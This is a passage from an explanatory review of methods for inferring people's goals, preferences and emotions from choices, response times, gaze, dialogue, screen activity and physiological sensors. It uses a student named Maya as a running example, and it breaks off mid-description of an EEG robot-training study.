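If an algorithm chooses from a fixed list of goals and the person's real goal isn't on it, the algorithm can only pick the nearest wrong one. The algorithm in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) instead proposes goals as the person acts. For example, when someone stacks the letter *i* on the letter *n*, it adds "pink" as a candidate, then uses inverse planning to test that candidate against the next moves. An assistant that infers goals from a person's screen needs a similar step, because nobody can list in advance everything a user might want.

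An observer can also misjudge what an agent wants when planning is difficult. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, describe an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one. When the route to the orange star is hard to work out, the agent settles for the blue one, even though the orange star is no further away than before. The Boltzmann rule can't explain the switch, because it depends only on what each option is worth, not on how hard it is to find. Their model jointly estimates what the agent wants and how much computation it spends on planning.

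In simulated mazes, the budget model predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, against 20% for a Boltzmann model, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used it to generate those moves. It inferred the agents' budgets almost perfectly. The researchers attribute its remaining errors to its estimates of what the agents wanted, and those estimates matter most for goal inference.

The gains nearly disappeared on human data. In a game where one player describes a colour and another picks it out, the budget model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time and a Boltzmann version 83.9%. When the researchers grouped the games by difficulty instead of by skill, the budget model did slightly worse. In chess it predicted 44.2% of moves, against 43.8% for the best rival. The estimated budgets were still plausible, because they rose with players' skill and with the time they had to think.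 So the model may help explain why someone struggles, even if it adds little to predictions of what they will do.

Each of these models could give a different account of Maya's evenings:

| Model | What it estimates | What it assumes about error | A possible reading of the piano evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rule | The goal | Lapses are random, and costly ones are rarer | Chance |
| Evans and colleagues | Preferences, beliefs and impatience | People have false beliefs or overvalue what is close at hand | She thinks that failing the exam is final, or the piano is simply there |
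| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | The goal and the current partial plan | People plan a few steps, act, and plan again | She plays "for ten minutes" first and doesn't foresee that it will be too late to study |
| Jacob and colleagues | What outcomes are worth, and the effort spent on planning | People stop searching when their budget runs out | After work, she can't face working out which chapter to start with |

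A designer can use the table to decide what else to record. If the effort of planning is what stops Maya from studying, we would expect her to study more on evenings when her assistant has already opened the right chapter. If she is stopped instead by a belief that failing is final, an open chapter shouldn't make much difference.

### Hesitation

How long someone takes to choose is evidence too. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) starts from a fact that specialists know well but rarely state, which is that how often a person chooses something reveals nothing about their preferences without some assumption about noise. In the paper's example, someone whose appetite for risk varies chooses repeatedly between a certain payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. They take the certain payment 60% of the time, but when they do gamble, they sometimes value the gamble far more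 than the certain payment, so on average the gamble is worth slightly more to them. Similarly, Maya could slightly prefer the piano on six evenings and much prefer studying on four.

Response times help because people generally decide faster when one option is much better than the other. If Maya would much rather study on her four study evenings, she should go to her desk quickly on those evenings and hesitate before the piano on the others. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues turn this into a precise condition. Suppose a person chooses *x* over *y* with probability *p*. Let *F*ₓ(*t*) be the share of their *x* choices that they make within time *t*, and define *F*ᵧ(*t*) in the same way for *y*. The data reveal a preference for *x* if, for every *t*,

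*F*ᵧ(*t*) ≤ [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × *F*ₓ(*t*)

In other words, at any cutoff time, the person must have chosen *x* at least as often as *y* among the decisions made by then.

Suppose that on each piano evening Maya decides within five seconds, and on each study evening she takes half a minute. The piano leads at five seconds by six to nil and at the end by six to four, so the condition reveals a preference for the piano. If the timings are the other way round, studying leads by four to nil at five seconds and the piano leads at the end. Neither option leads throughout, so the condition reveals no preference at all. Hesitation can therefore stop the assistant from reading too much into the six-to-four split. But it can't reverse it, because the preferred option always has to lead at the end as well. (Ten evenings are also far too few in practice, since the theorem is about complete distributions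 of response times.)

If the noise is symmetric, decision times can reveal a person's preference between two options they never had to choose between. Suppose Maya usually picks the piano over studying, but slowly, and usually picks the piano over television, but fast. She must then like the piano only a little more than studying and much more than television, so she prefers studying to television. The correct time to compare for each pair is the (1 − *p*)/*p* percentile of her piano decisions, where *p* is the proportion of choices in which she picks the piano, rather than the average or median. If she picks the piano over studying 75% of the time, this is the time within which she makes the fastest third of those piano decisions.

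Some experimental evidence supports using timing in this way. Chabris, Laibson and colleagues asked people to choose between money now and more money later, and estimated how heavily each person discounted the future. Estimates from response times alone were nearly identical to estimates from the choices. This is encouraging for short laboratory decisions, where the experimenter knows what the options were and when each decision began.

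An assistant at home has neither advantage. Maya may pause because the phone rings. Habit is a worse problem, because it speeds up a choice without making the chosen option more valuable to her. If she goes straight to the piano every evening because she always has, her speed would count as evidence of a strong preference under this method. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that their condition tolerates independent noise in response times, but they acknowledge that impulsive tendencies are a complication.

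### Gaze

People tend to look at things before they reach for them. Reuben Aronson and Henny Admoni reported in 2022 that gaze complements control input when a system predicts the goal of someone operating a robot remotely.

A glance is much weaker evidence of a goal like qualifying as a lawyer than of one that is only moments away, such as picking up a particular object. Maya might look at her textbook before sitting down to play because she wishes she were studying, because she feels guilty about giving up, or because someone has left a cup on it.

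An assistant can still include gaze in the same calculation as the evenings if it can estimate how likely the glance is under each goal. Suppose that 60% of people who want to qualify would glance at the book, and 30% of those who don't. One glance would then halve the odds that Maya has given up, and with *β* at 1 the probability would fall from 65% to 48%. These percentages are invented, and a designer would have to measure the real ones. The assistant also shouldn't halve the odds again for every further glance, since ten glances in one evening probably have the same cause.

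### When the goal changes partway through

All the calculations so far assume that Maya wanted the same thing on all ten evenings, so they ignore the order of the evenings, which could matter. Suppose she studied on the first four evenings and played on the last six. With *β* at 1, this sequence is about 55 times more likely if she changed her mind after the fourth evening than if she never wanted to qualify, and about 400 times more likely than if she wanted to qualify throughout. The assistant must weigh those ratios against the low prior probability that she would change her mind at exactly that point. As with indecision, the assistant can't consider a change of mind unless it is on the list.

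Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, built a robot cook that looks for changes in a person's goal. It has a list of 30 recipes and a bank of action sequences for making each one. As the person works, it tracks several subsets of their past actions and checks whether any still fits a recipe. If none does, it infers that the person has switched recipes. It then decides which earlier steps still count, discarding those that few recipes share before those that many share. The robot also does the steps that are useful for many recipes itself, which leaves the person with the distinctive steps that reveal more about what they are making.

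The researchers simulated all 870 ways of switching from one recipe to another. The simulated person changed their mind once, at a random moment, and in one condition also made a mistake on 10% of their steps. In both conditions, the robot settled on the new recipe sooner and wasted fewer steps than a robot using an earlier method that relies on the most recent actions. When the person never switched, both robots settled on the right recipe at about the same point.

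The physical test had one participant, a researcher who began a berry smoothie and then switched to a fruit parfait. The robot detected the switch when the researcher put the yogurt in the glass instead of the blender. This depended on conditions that rarely hold outside a kitchen experiment: the robot has a complete list of possible goals, the partners take turns, and no action can happen twice. Maya spends her evenings repeating the same two actions, so there may be no single action that reveals a change of goal.

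### Adding words to actions

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, combines what people do with what they say. For example, a person might ask for "a quick Italian dinner" and start boiling water. A language model proposes meals that fit both the request and the actions so far, and the robot updates the list as the person goes on. When its uncertainty is high enough, the robot asks the question whose answer is expected to reduce it most, such as whether the person wants red or white sauce.

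The researchers ran 967 simulated meals in which the robot had no list of recipes to choose from. The last column counts the unnecessary steps it caused per meal:

| What the robot used | Top guess correct | Right meal in top three guesses | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 49.8% | 87.3% | 11.8 |
| Conversation only | 56.7% | 89.8% | 13.4 |
| Actions and language | 57.5% | 98.1% | 4.9 |
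| Actions, language and questions | 75.2% | 98.8% | 4.1 |

Combining the two sources hardly improved the robot's top guess over conversation alone, but it cut the extra steps by more than half. This is probably because many steps are useful for several similar meals, so the robot can help without knowing exactly which one the person wants. Asking questions improved the top guess much more, and the robot needed only about two per meal. With a larger language model, the top guess was right 78.9% of the time.

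The simulated cooks always knew what they wanted, and their goal never changed. The only trials with people were three demonstrations with members of the research group, in which the robot computed for 12 to 14 seconds before each step. Saying whether she still wants to be a lawyer may be much harder for Maya than choosing a sauce would be for a cook.

But the robot's rule for when to ask is useful in her case. The robot measures its uncertainty by *entropy*, which is highest when every goal is equally likely. It asks when that uncertainty, as a fraction of the maximum, exceeds the disruption of interrupting, rated on a similar scale. The assistant's uncertainty about Maya is 94% of the maximum with *β* at 1 and 84% with *β* at 0.2. The two settings lead to different conclusions about what she probably wants, but under both the assistant would ask her unless interrupting her were very disruptive.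 It therefore doesn't have to settle how reliable her choices are before it asks.

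## Inferring long-term goals from computer use and conversation

A count of Maya's evenings records only whether she studied or played the piano on each one. Her computer holds much more, including her searches and her messages to her sister. For a long time, software could make little use of this. *The Lumiere Project* (2013) describes Microsoft research from the 1990s on programs that estimated a user's goal from signs the designers had chosen by hand, such as exploring several menus or closing a dialog box soon after opening it. The early versions mostly ignored the meaning of the user's documents.

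Language models can read the documents. They also remove the need for a fixed list of goals, because they can propose goals in words, rate how well each fits the evidence and discard those that fit badly.

### Proposing goals and pruning them

*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to generate candidate goals and calculate their likelihoods. The model plays a person with a particular goal, and the likelihood is how probable the user's actual words would be coming from that person. For example, "I'd like something sweet" is more probable from someone who wants cocoa than from someone who wants noodles.

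The system also has the model play a person with no particular goal. If the user's words are more probable from that person than from someone with any of the listed goals, none of those goals explains the words well, so the system prompts the model for new ones. This would happen if the user asked for "something refreshing" when the list contained only cocoa and noodles.

The method is called GOOD, short for "goals from open-ended dialogue". A later version, in *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), replaces the role-play with comparisons. An *assistance game* is a mathematical model in which a machine helps a person whose goal only the person knows. "Open-universe" means that the designer doesn't fix the possible goals in advance. A shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients" and later add "don't buy dairy". The algorithm works like this:

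1. The system talks to the user, and a language model proposes sets of goals that fit the conversation.
2. The model compares a sample of these sets in pairs and judges which of each pair is more likely. The winner gets 2 points on its win score and the loser gets 2 on its loss score. If both seem likely, each gets 1 win point, and if both seem unlikely, each gets 1 loss point.
3. The system estimates each set's win rate as (*w* + 1)/(*w* + *l* + 2), where *w* and *l* are its win and loss scores.
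4. It drops any set whose loss score reaches 7. It may act on a set whose estimated win rate is at least 85%, if the variance of the estimate is also low enough.
5. It takes an action or asks another question, and repeats.

A set of goals that wins its first three comparisons has an estimated win rate of 7/8, or 88%, so the system may act on those goals. A loss in the fourth would lower the estimate to 70%. The win rate isn't the probability that the goals are right, because a wrong set can beat worse ones. Further comparisons based on the same conversation also make the estimate look more certain without adding evidence about the person.

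Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping and on a simulated household robot, comparing it with a system that had the whole conversation but kept no explicit list of goals. Human raters gave the groceries 75% with GOOD and 65% without it, and the robot's work 63% with GOOD and 44% without it. A simpler version, which prompted the language model for the most likely goals, scored 77% on groceries and 62% on the robot's work. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping an explicit list of goals, and little from the win rates.

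A language model, GPT-4o-mini, played both the assistant and the user in every conversation, working from 14 written profiles. One simulated shopper was Emily, a freelance writer with a dairy allergy whose favourite cake was a vegan carrot cake with cashew frosting. These shoppers always knew what they wanted, as did the simulated cooks in the earlier kitchen tests, but Maya may not.

### How well models detect what people leave unsaid

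GOOD also depends on the language model's judgement of what a speaker wants. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 16 models infer needs that a user only implies. In one dialogue, a user preparing an event installation ends by saying they will load the car after work. A good reply suggests packing in reverse order, so that the things they need first come out first.

When the user's need could be inferred from a single detail early in the conversation, the best model responded well 72.9% of the time. When the user had signalled that the task was finished, the best result was 37.2%, and 14 of the 16 models scored below 20%. This may be partly because models often close a conversation with a pleasantry. Language models also played the users and judged the replies. The test dates from May, so newer models may do better.

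A need to pack the car sensibly is still a long way from a hidden goal. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, came closer with planning puzzles that resemble the earlier problem of the robot and the tea. Each model saw some of a simulated user's goals, along with the plan the user expected the robot to follow, and had to name the goals the user had left out. No model asked a question until the researchers told it to. These are some of the results:

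| Model and type of puzzle | Share of hidden goals found | Hidden goals exactly right | Exactly right after asking questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, rovers | 75% | 56% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, satellites | 55% | 15% | 16% |
| Gemma-4-26B, stacking blocks | 33% | 18% | 55% |
| Gemma-4-26B, satellites | 30% | 8% | 9% |

Asking questions helped Gemma greatly with the blocks but made little difference in the other rows. It also made the models more likely to invent goals that the user didn't have. On average, Qwen did so in 11% of its answers before asking questions and 36% afterwards. Another language model played the user and sometimes gave false answers, which probably contributed. The models tested were fairly small, so the figures are a poor guide to what the largest ones can do.

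An explicit step for inferring intent can improve an assistant's overall score but make it worse at finding latent goals. *AURA* (2026) tested assistants on 100 requests, each with an unstated need for information. An assistant that inferred the user's intent scored 0.80 out of 1 for covering those needs, compared with 0.73 for one without that step and 0.22 for one that took each request literally. But on the items classed as latent goals, the step lowered the score by 0.09, so the test gives no reason to expect the same method to find Maya's long-term goals.

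### From screenshots to statements about a person

A system that watches the screen has more evidence than one that only talks to the user. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) introduces a *general user model*, a list of plain-language statements about a person, each with a confidence score. A language model proposes statements from screenshots or emails, retrieves related statements from the list and revises them.

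For example, the system recorded with a confidence of 6 out of 10 that one of the researchers looked at ice cream recipes while writing. After he sent recipes to a colleague during a meeting, it inferred with a confidence of 10 that recipes regularly distracted him. Each statement also decays at its own rate, so "is debugging a memory leak" fades sooner than "is a PhD student".

Eighteen people gave the system their last 200 emails and judged 76% of its statements correct. Versions that couldn't retrieve earlier statements scored 73% and 74%, so retrieval made no clear difference to accuracy. It did make the confidence scores more trustworthy. The *Brier score*, which is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the truth, was 0.17 for the full system and 0.36 for a version that revised its statements without retrieval. (Lower is better, and always saying 50% would score 0.25.)

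Many of the statements were modest, such as one that someone found a website's notifications annoying. The system also wrongly treated a phishing email as evidence of its recipient's interests. If a law school's advertising filled Maya's inbox, her assistant could make the same mistake.

### Tempo: from clicks to strivings

We can know what someone is doing, and even what interests them, without knowing why they are doing it. Sapkota and colleagues, who gave the earlier example of the family planning a move, built a system called Tempo to infer the reasons. It organises screenshots into four levels. The top level is the *striving*, psychologist Robert Emmons's term for an ongoing pursuit that outlasts any single project. The examples for Maya are invented.

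| Level | What it describes | Example for Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | One thing happening on the screen | Scrolling through the exam timetable |
| Action | A run of operations with one purpose | Checking whether the exam clashes with a deadline at work |
| Activity | A recurring pattern of actions with a shared motive | Fitting the course around her job |
| Striving | A long-term pursuit behind one or more activities | Trying to build a career beyond accountancy |

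Before Tempo starts collecting screenshots, the person answers 12 questions about their roles, routines, pressures and priorities. One model then describes the screenshots in words and extracts the operations. When enough operations have accumulated, or the person stops for a while, the system groups them into actions, starting a new action wherever the purpose seems to change, even if the application stays the same. It records which actions follow one another or overlap, and uses those links to propose activities. It compares each proposed activity with the existing ones, then matches it to one of them, revises one, merges several or creates a new one. Finally, it proposes strivings and checks them for duplicates and for any that are too broad.

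Tempo's inferences can go far beyond what appears on screen. Over several days, one of the researchers watched classical music videos, ordered food, followed election news and looked into health-monitoring services for family. Tempo inferred that the researcher was trying to preserve their cultural identity and family ties while living abroad.

### What the week-long study found

Nineteen people joined a study of Tempo, and 14 provided enough data for the analysis. Tempo ran on their laptops for seven days alongside two other versions, one without the self-description and one without either the self-description or the hierarchy. Participants then rated the strivings from all three versions without knowing which version had produced each one.

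They rated 80% of the full system's strivings at least 1 for accuracy on a scale from −3 to +3, compared with 79% for each of the other two versions. But accuracy was an easy test to pass, because the question was only whether a statement described something the person did or tried to do.

The self-description did help Tempo pick out what people cared about. Participants agreed that 87% of the strivings it inferred with the self-description captured something that currently mattered to them, compared with 73% of those it inferred without it. The researchers didn't ask people to state their goals, but six of the 12 questions asked what mattered to them most, or concerned them most, in areas such as work and relationships. Some of the gain could therefore have come from Tempo repeating their answers.

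The hierarchy made the whole set of strivings 0.72 points more representative on the same scale. The largest gain was in whether the set reflected what mattered to the person and not just what they did. On that measure, when neither version had the self-description, the average was 0.79 with the hierarchy and 0.07 without it. For one student who was making a game, the version without the hierarchy described fine-tuning how the game felt to play, while the full system described building a professional identity outside his degree.

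Both gains are uncertain because the study had so few participants. The 95% interval for the hierarchy's effect runs from 0.10 to 1.34, and the interval for the self-description's effect on individual strivings runs from 0.03 to 0.57. The median participant contributed only 1,498 usable screenshots, or about three hours of active use at the study's sampling rate. The data also cover only a week, which is too short to tell whether a striving lasts.

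Tempo's errors were often confident. It inferred that one participant was moving into software engineering, which they were not. Another participant thought their questionnaire answers had led Tempo to read too much into mundane actions. Tempo also merged unrelated activities that looked alike or happened at about the same time. It over-represented work, probably because people do more of their work than of their private lives on a laptop. For Maya, this would create the opposite bias from counting her evenings, because her computer would record the law course and her accounting but not her playing an acoustic piano.

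### How corrections bind later inferences

Tempo lets people correct its account of them. They can rewrite a striving or activity, move an activity under a different striving, merge items or remove them. When one of the researchers saw that Tempo had misclassified administrative messages as an attempt to build a professional community, they only had to remove that activity for Tempo to move the underlying actions to a research activity and merge two strivings into one.

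Later inferences must not undo these edits. Tempo marks each edited item and instructs the language model to leave it alone. If the model tries to rename, merge or delete it anyway, separate code blocks the change. Tempo also instructs the model not to recreate a goal that the person has rejected.

When participants could trace strivings through a hierarchy of activities and actions, 93% said they could understand why the system had generated each goal, compared with 43% when they saw only screenshots. The two displays also showed different strivings, so the layout may not explain the whole gap. Some participants could tell that a striving was wrong but didn't know what to replace it with, and wanted Tempo to suggest alternatives.

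Binding edits protect the person from being overruled, but they can become outdated. If Maya writes "trying to qualify as a lawyer" in September and loses interest by December, Tempo will keep her wording until she changes it. The researchers suggest asking people to revisit old strivings. Their study included only one editing session, so it couldn't show whether corrections improve later inferences. A person's approval also doesn't prove that a striving is right, since several participants accepted flattering ones without checking the evidence, and a description can change how people see themselves.

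### What Maya's messages and browsing could add

The assistant couldn't tell from the ten evenings whether she was afraid or exhausted. It expected frightened and exhausted students to spend those evenings the same way, so the ratio between the two groups stayed at five to three. Her browsing could distinguish the two, because a frightened student and a tired one would probably look for different things.

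*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) recommends combining several kinds of trace, including reworded searches, time spent on a page, abandoned tasks and follow-through, such as making a payment after a chat. For Maya, paying the exam fee would be stronger evidence than reading about the exam.

Suppose the assistant has applied the lenient model to her evenings, so it starts with a 57% probability that she wants to qualify. It then sees one of the following. The percentages in the middle columns are invented, and give the chance that someone in each group would do it:

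| What Maya does | Fears the exam | Exhausted | No longer wants to qualify | New probability that she wants to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the rules on resits | 40% | 10% | 5% | 88% |
| Looks for a slower timetable | 10% | 40% | 5% | 85% |
| Reads the refund policy | 20% | 20% | 60% | 31% |

The first two searches lead to similar probabilities that she wants to qualify, but to different explanations of her evenings. The probability that she fears the exam is 77% after the search about resits, while the probability that she is exhausted is 60% after the search for a slower timetable. The assistant would have good reason to offer different help in each case.

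Many systems that read browsing records never do this calculation. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) uses a language model to turn web activity into statements about a user's beliefs and intentions. The model proposes these statements directly, without working out explicit likelihoods, because calculating a posterior over every possible statement would be intractable. This makes the method practical, but Maya has no percentages to dispute if she thinks the assistant has inferred too much from a search.

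Her messages might reveal a motive that her searches wouldn't, such as a remark to her sister that she only enrolled to please their father. But people adjust what they write to suit the reader. If she tells her father that the course is going well and her sister that she is sick of it, the assistant has to consider what she would say to each of them if she wanted to take the course herself, and what she would say if she were taking it only to please him, rather than give the two messages equal weight.

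Sapkota and colleagues argue that more data may not settle the matter. Their study doesn't test this directly, because it didn't compare different amounts of observation, but the claim is plausible. Maya might read the refund policy every night because she plans to leave, or because knowing that she could leave makes the exam less frightening. If people with either reason would read it equally often, seeing her do so on a hundred more nights wouldn't help the assistant work out which reason is hers.

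## Inferring emotion, judgement and intention from the face, body and brain

Browsing records can't show why Maya keeps reading the refund policy, but a sensor might. If she finds the policy reassuring, her pulse should fall while she reads it. Sensors can also pick up changes that people don't mention and sometimes don't notice. But a watch only detects blood flow, so the assistant still has to work out whether a change reflects relief or something else.

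That depends on what it is looking for. *Arousal* is how activated someone is, from drowsy to frantic, and *valence* is how pleasant or unpleasant they feel. Terror and delight are both high in arousal but opposite in valence. Knowing both measures still doesn't identify an emotion, since anger and fear are both unpleasant and highly arousing. An *evaluation* is a judgement that something is good, bad or mistaken, and people can make one without much feeling. Maya might notice that her assistant has put a lecture on the wrong day and simply move it. A brain scanner might also detect that she intends to open a book in the next few seconds, but she could have that intention without any lasting wish to be a lawyer.

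### What each signal measures

| Signal | What the sensor measures | What it tracks best | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial movement | Muscle movements, from video or from electrodes on the skin | Visible expressions and, with electrodes, some of valence | Whether a frown means anger, effort or bright light |
| Voice | Pitch, loudness, speed and tone | Arousal | Valence, unless the system also uses the words |
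| Skin conductance | How easily a tiny current crosses the skin, which depends on sweat | Arousal | Valence, and what caused the arousal |
| Heart rate | The timing of heartbeats | Physical effort and arousal | Which emotion it is, if any |
| Pupil size | The width of the pupil | Light, arousal and mental effort | Whether the person likes what they see |
| EEG (electroencephalography) | Voltages at the scalp from large groups of brain cells | Sleep, alertness and fast responses to events | Most of the content of thought |
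| Brain imaging | Blood oxygen (functional MRI, or fMRI) or magnetic fields (magnetoencephalography, or MEG) | Where activity changes (fMRI) or when (MEG) | Which mental process caused the change |
| Implants | Electrical activity right next to the electrodes | Attempted movement and speech, if the electrodes are in the right place | Activity in the rest of the brain |

Arousal is the easiest inner state to measure. Bradley, Miccoli and colleagues found in 2008 that people's pupils widened more for emotional pictures than for neutral ones, whether the pictures were pleasant or unpleasant. If Maya's pupils widen when she sees the exam timetable, she could be excited or alarmed. She could also be counting the days left to revise, or sitting in a darker room than usual.

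Valence is harder to infer than arousal. Larsen, Norris and Cacioppo reported in 2003 that activity in the muscle that draws the brows together fell steadily as people felt more positive about what they saw or heard. But measuring this activity takes electrodes on the face, and people also knit their brows when they concentrate. Software that analyses voices has also long judged arousal better than valence. Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Dawn of the Transformer Era in Speech Emotion Recognition*, found that newer models were much better at valence, largely because they had learned to use the words spoken, which helps if Maya complains about the course out loud but not if she sighs.

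A reading's meaning also depends on what the designer calibrated it against. Military Times' *AI-powered military neurotech* (2026) describes $500 headphones from the company Neurable, which use EEG sensors to measure focus. The algorithm matches a wearer's brainwaves to how quickly and accurately people finish tasks with and without distractions. When the signals resemble those of flagging attention, an app suggests a break. "Focus" here means having brainwaves like those of someone doing well on the tasks. If Maya's score fell during contract law, she might be tired, bored, or thinking hard about whether to leave.

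### Whether faces reveal emotions

Many products that claim to recognise emotions assume that each emotion has its own facial expression. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues examined that assumption in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). An expression is a *reliable* sign of an emotion if people usually make it when they feel that emotion, and a *specific* one if they rarely make it otherwise. They concluded that people scowl more often when angry than chance would predict, but still do so less than about 30% of the times they are angry. People also scowl when they are concentrating or hear a bad joke. How people express anger, fear and other emotions also varies with the culture and the situation.

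For a system that watches someone all day, low specificity can be the bigger problem. Suppose Maya is angry in 5% of the moments she spends at her desk, and scowls in 30% of her angry moments and 10% of the others. Only the 30% comes from the research, and it is generous. In 1,000 moments, she would scowl 15 times in anger and 95 times for other reasons. If a camera reported anger at every scowl, 86% of its reports would be wrong.

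Other researchers find much more order in faces. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) used machine learning to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries. Each of the 16 expressions tended to appear in particular contexts, such as weddings or sporting events, and 70% of these associations held across 12 regions of the world. This is good evidence that facial movements are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they reveal feelings, because nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt. Barrett also pointed out in a commentary that the software had learned to label expressions from the judgements of English speakers in India.

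Both findings can be true, because an expression can be more common at weddings all over the world and still be a poor guide to what one guest feels. The video study gives the assistant a reason to consider the situation along with the face. In Maya's case, that means recording what was on the screen when she scowled.

### Whether emotions have bodily fingerprints

The same dispute exists about the *autonomic nervous system*, which controls involuntary functions such as heartbeat and sweating. On one view, fear, anger and sadness each have a characteristic bodily pattern, or fingerprint. On Barrett's view, an emotion such as fear is a varied collection of episodes, so fear before an exam and fear of a dog needn't have the same pattern, because they prepare a person to do different things.

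In *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (2018), Siegel, Sands and colleagues tested whether each emotion has a distinct bodily pattern. Their meta-analysis covered 202 studies that induced emotions in healthy adults in the laboratory. Emotions clearly affected the body, with average increases in 59% of the bodily measures. But the pattern of increases didn't clearly distinguish one emotion from another, and responses to the same emotion varied a lot between studies. Differences in method, such as whether researchers used films or asked people to imagine something, explained little of that variation.

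Researchers who do find distinct patterns usually look at several measures at once. Sylvia Kreibig reviewed 134 publications in 2010 and concluded that bodily responses differ considerably between emotions. Kragel and LaBar (2013) played film and music clips to people while recording their skin conductance, heartbeat, breathing and stomach activity. A classification algorithm identified people's emotional states from these measures with 58% accuracy, far above chance, and from their own ratings of how they felt with 88% accuracy.

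A classifier can succeed on one set of recordings even if no emotion has a fingerprint that holds across laboratories, because it only has to tell apart those people's responses to those clips. Kragel and LaBar also picked clips to produce one emotion each from a short list. An assistant that watched Maya at her desk would face mixtures of emotions that nobody had chosen in advance, such as dread of the exam along with guilt about the piano. Nobody has shown that a classifier of this kind can separate those two. The laboratory result may therefore be the best case for sensors, and even there, asking people was more accurate.

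### What a raised pulse does to the odds

In 2006, the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack called a common mistake in reading brain scans *reverse inference*. An experiment shows that a mental process activates part of the brain, and someone then treats activity in that part as proof that the process is happening. This works only if other processes rarely activate that part.

Poldrack worked through an example with Broca's area, a region that neuroscientists associate with language. In a database of imaging results, it was active in about 19% of the comparisons that involved language and 8% of those that didn't. If we start with a 50% chance that a person is using language, activity in Broca's area raises that chance only to 69%.

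Maya's pulse is even weaker evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70% of students who fear failing would have a raised heart rate when they open the course page, and so would 60% of those who want to leave. If the two explanations start out equally likely, a raised heart rate only increases the probability of fear from 0.5 to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.6), or about 0.54. So a raised pulse hardly helps to tell the two explanations apart, even though most students who fear failing would have one.

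The same calculation can include all three explanations of her evenings. Suppose that only 30% of exhausted students would have a raised rate, and start from the probabilities that the lenient model gave after the ten evenings:

| Explanation | Probability before the reading | Chance of a raised pulse | Probability after the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to qualify, fears the exam | 36% | 70% | 44% |
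| Wants to qualify, exhausted | 21% | 30% | 11% |
| No longer wants to qualify | 43% | 60% | 45% |
| Probability of wanting to qualify | 57% | | 55% |

The reading makes exhaustion a good deal less likely. But it hardly changes the probability that she wants to be a lawyer.

A watch takes readings all day, but these readings, like her repeated glances at the textbook, probably share a cause, so the assistant shouldn't count each one as independent evidence. If it treated ten raised readings as independent, the probability of fear against wanting to leave would rise from 0.54 to 0.82. If it also had the two figures the wrong way round, with 60% for fear and 70% for wanting to leave, the same ten readings would make it just as confident that she wanted to leave.

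The assistant would learn more from a comparison whose result depends on which explanation is true. A student who fears the exam might react to the exam timetable but not to the lecture notes, while one who wants to leave and feels guilty about giving up might react to both. Suppose that 60% of the frightened students, but only 20% of those who want to leave, would react to the timetable alone. Seeing that pattern would raise the probability of fear from 50% to 75%. Someone would have to measure those percentages in real students before the assistant could rely on them.

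### What watches detect in everyday life

Results are much weaker outside the laboratory, where there is no experimenter who knows what has just happened to the participant. In a study published in 2025, Siepe, Fried and colleagues followed about 800 students for three months. The students wore Garmin watches, which calculate a stress score mainly from heart rate and its variability, and several times a day they answered questions about how they felt. Fried described the correlation between the watch's stress score and the students' own ratings as basically zero. For about a quarter of the students, the score tended to indicate stress when they said they felt the opposite. The watch's sleep data matched the students' answers more closely.

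The students' answers aren't perfect either, because people can be stressed without noticing. But if the watch had detected stress that the students missed, we would still expect the two measures to agree most of the time. A simpler explanation is that the score responds to arousal in general, including the pleasant kind.

In a longer study from the University of Geneva, *Digital biomarkers for brain health*, Matias, Haas and colleagues (2026) analysed 82 healthy adults aged 45 or over who wore a watch for ten months. The researchers used the watch's records of heart rate, sleep and activity, along with data on the weather and air pollution, to predict 21 measures of thinking and mood, which participants completed about every three months. Six of the measures were emotional: anxiety, depression, hostility, stress, and positive and negative affect.

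In all six cases, the target was a questionnaire score. The models therefore predicted what people would say about their anxiety rather than detecting the anxiety itself, and could be no more accurate about anxiety than the questionnaire was.

The average errors were 7.3% for anxiety and 8.1% for stress on the researchers' scaled measure, but errors can be this small simply because people's answers don't vary much. The researchers therefore compared each model with a constant guess, the average across all participants. The models did significantly better on three of the 21 measures, all of them tests of thinking. The constant guess did significantly better on hostility, and there was no significant difference on the other five emotional measures. These results came from the best of many model variants for each measure. Matias and colleagues reasonably say that a bigger sample might reveal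 small gains, but this study gives no good reason to think that a watch can track a healthy person's mood over several months. The models used only daily summaries, so the study didn't test moment-by-moment inference.

A system might do better if it learned one person's patterns. Hoemann, Khan and colleagues (2020) had people wear sensors that prompted them to report their feelings whenever their heart activity changed while they were sitting still. People had recurring bodily patterns, but how many they had and which feelings went with them differed from person to person. Maya's assistant could use the same method to learn what her racing pulse usually means. However, it would have to ask her quite often, and it would then be predicting her answers.

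### The brain's response to a mistake

EEG can detect evaluations as well as states. When people notice a mistake, whether their own or a machine's, the voltage at the scalp changes in a characteristic way within about half a second. This change, called an *error-related potential*, is involuntary, so it could in principle let a person correct a robot just by watching it. Researchers at MIT and Boston University showed in 2017 that this could work live, with a robot that sorted objects into two bins and switched its choice when it detected the signal.

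Two studies from Korea University went further and used the signal to train a robot. In the first, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used a simulated arm that had to pick up a red can and carry it to a target without hitting a lemon, a cereal box and other obstacles. The training worked as follows:

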